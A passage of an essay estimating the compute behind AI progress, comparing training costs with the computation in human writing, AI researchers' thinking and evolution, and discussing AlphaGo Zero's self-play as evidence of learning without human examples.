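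Estimates of efficiency also depend on the test used. One possible test is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text and which OpenAI and Anthropic have both published for their models. Anyone who also knew the compute used for each model could work out how much less compute it takes to reach the same loss. This comparison would miss savings in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, because pretraining loss doesn't depend on that stage (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

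Finding better methods also takes compute. Suppose one company uses a tenth of its research compute on final runs and the rest on experiments that triple the efficiency of its methods each year. Another company with the same amount of compute stops experimenting and uses all of it on final runs. At first the second company's runs are ten times as large, and it stays ahead for about two years. After that, the first company's methods are more than ten times as efficient as the second's, and its lead keeps growing. Experiments are therefore a poor use of compute for any single model but a very good one for a long series of models. The example assumes that neither company can copy the other. If they could, letting someone else do the experiments would be much more attractive.

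### What AI development inherited

Language models learn from text written by people who have evolved brains and were taught the discoveries of earlier generations. The people who design the models have evolved brains too. None of the totals so far include the evolution of those brains or the work behind those discoveries.

In *Animals vs Ghosts*, a post from October 2025, Andrej Karpathy described pretraining as "our crappy evolution". Animals are born with much already built into their brains, so they can learn from experience at once. A network starts with random weights, and Karpathy sees imitation of human text as the practical way to bring it to a point where it can start learning by trial and error. This fits Gan and Isola's finding that random search worked well only around pretrained models.

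A rough calculation gives an upper limit on the computation that went into the text. About 10^11 people have ever lived, and if each brain performed 10^24 FLOP, all human thought took 10^35 FLOP. The text took less, because many of those people died in childhood and most of what the others thought was never written down. The upper limit is a millionth of the evolution anchor, or about 300 years of evolution at Cotra's rate, but at least 10,000 times everything that AI chips have ever computed.

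Counting only the time spent writing gives a lower figure. If people wrote GPT-3's 300 billion tokens at one token per second, and their brains performed 10^15 FLOP/s, the writing took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Training GPT-3 on that text took about a thousandth as much. The writing figure leaves out the writers' years of education and all the research, arguments and mistakes they were reporting.

The designers' thinking adds less computation. If 100,000 people have spent ten years each working on AI, at 2,000 hours a year, their brains have performed about 7 × 10^27 FLOP in that time. That is close to the 10^28 FLOP that GPT-6 Astra may have taken, including experiments.

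An estimate of how much compute the next model will take can leave these amounts out, because the text and the engineers already exist. An estimate of how hard it is to find intelligence from scratch has to include them, and it can't stop at 10^35 FLOP. Evolution produced the writers' brains, so its own 10^41 FLOP must be counted too. Counted this way, AI development can never take less compute than evolution, however efficient its methods become. The small totals for AI show how much compute a search can save by starting from what evolution and culture have already found, but not how much it would need without them.

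Systems that learn without human examples are better evidence on that second question. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting with random moves and knowing only the rules. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Within its first day of training, it had also overtaken a similar network trained on human games, so the human examples were not essential and may even have limited that network's play.

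AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself to learn Go without examples of human play. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. AlphaGo Zero could get this practice because a computer can play Go very quickly and tell with certainty who has won. People had also designed its network and its way of looking ahead. AutoML-Zero went further and evolved its learning programs from empty ones, but only for small tasks with known answers. Neither system had to learn in a world rich enough to favour general intelligence.
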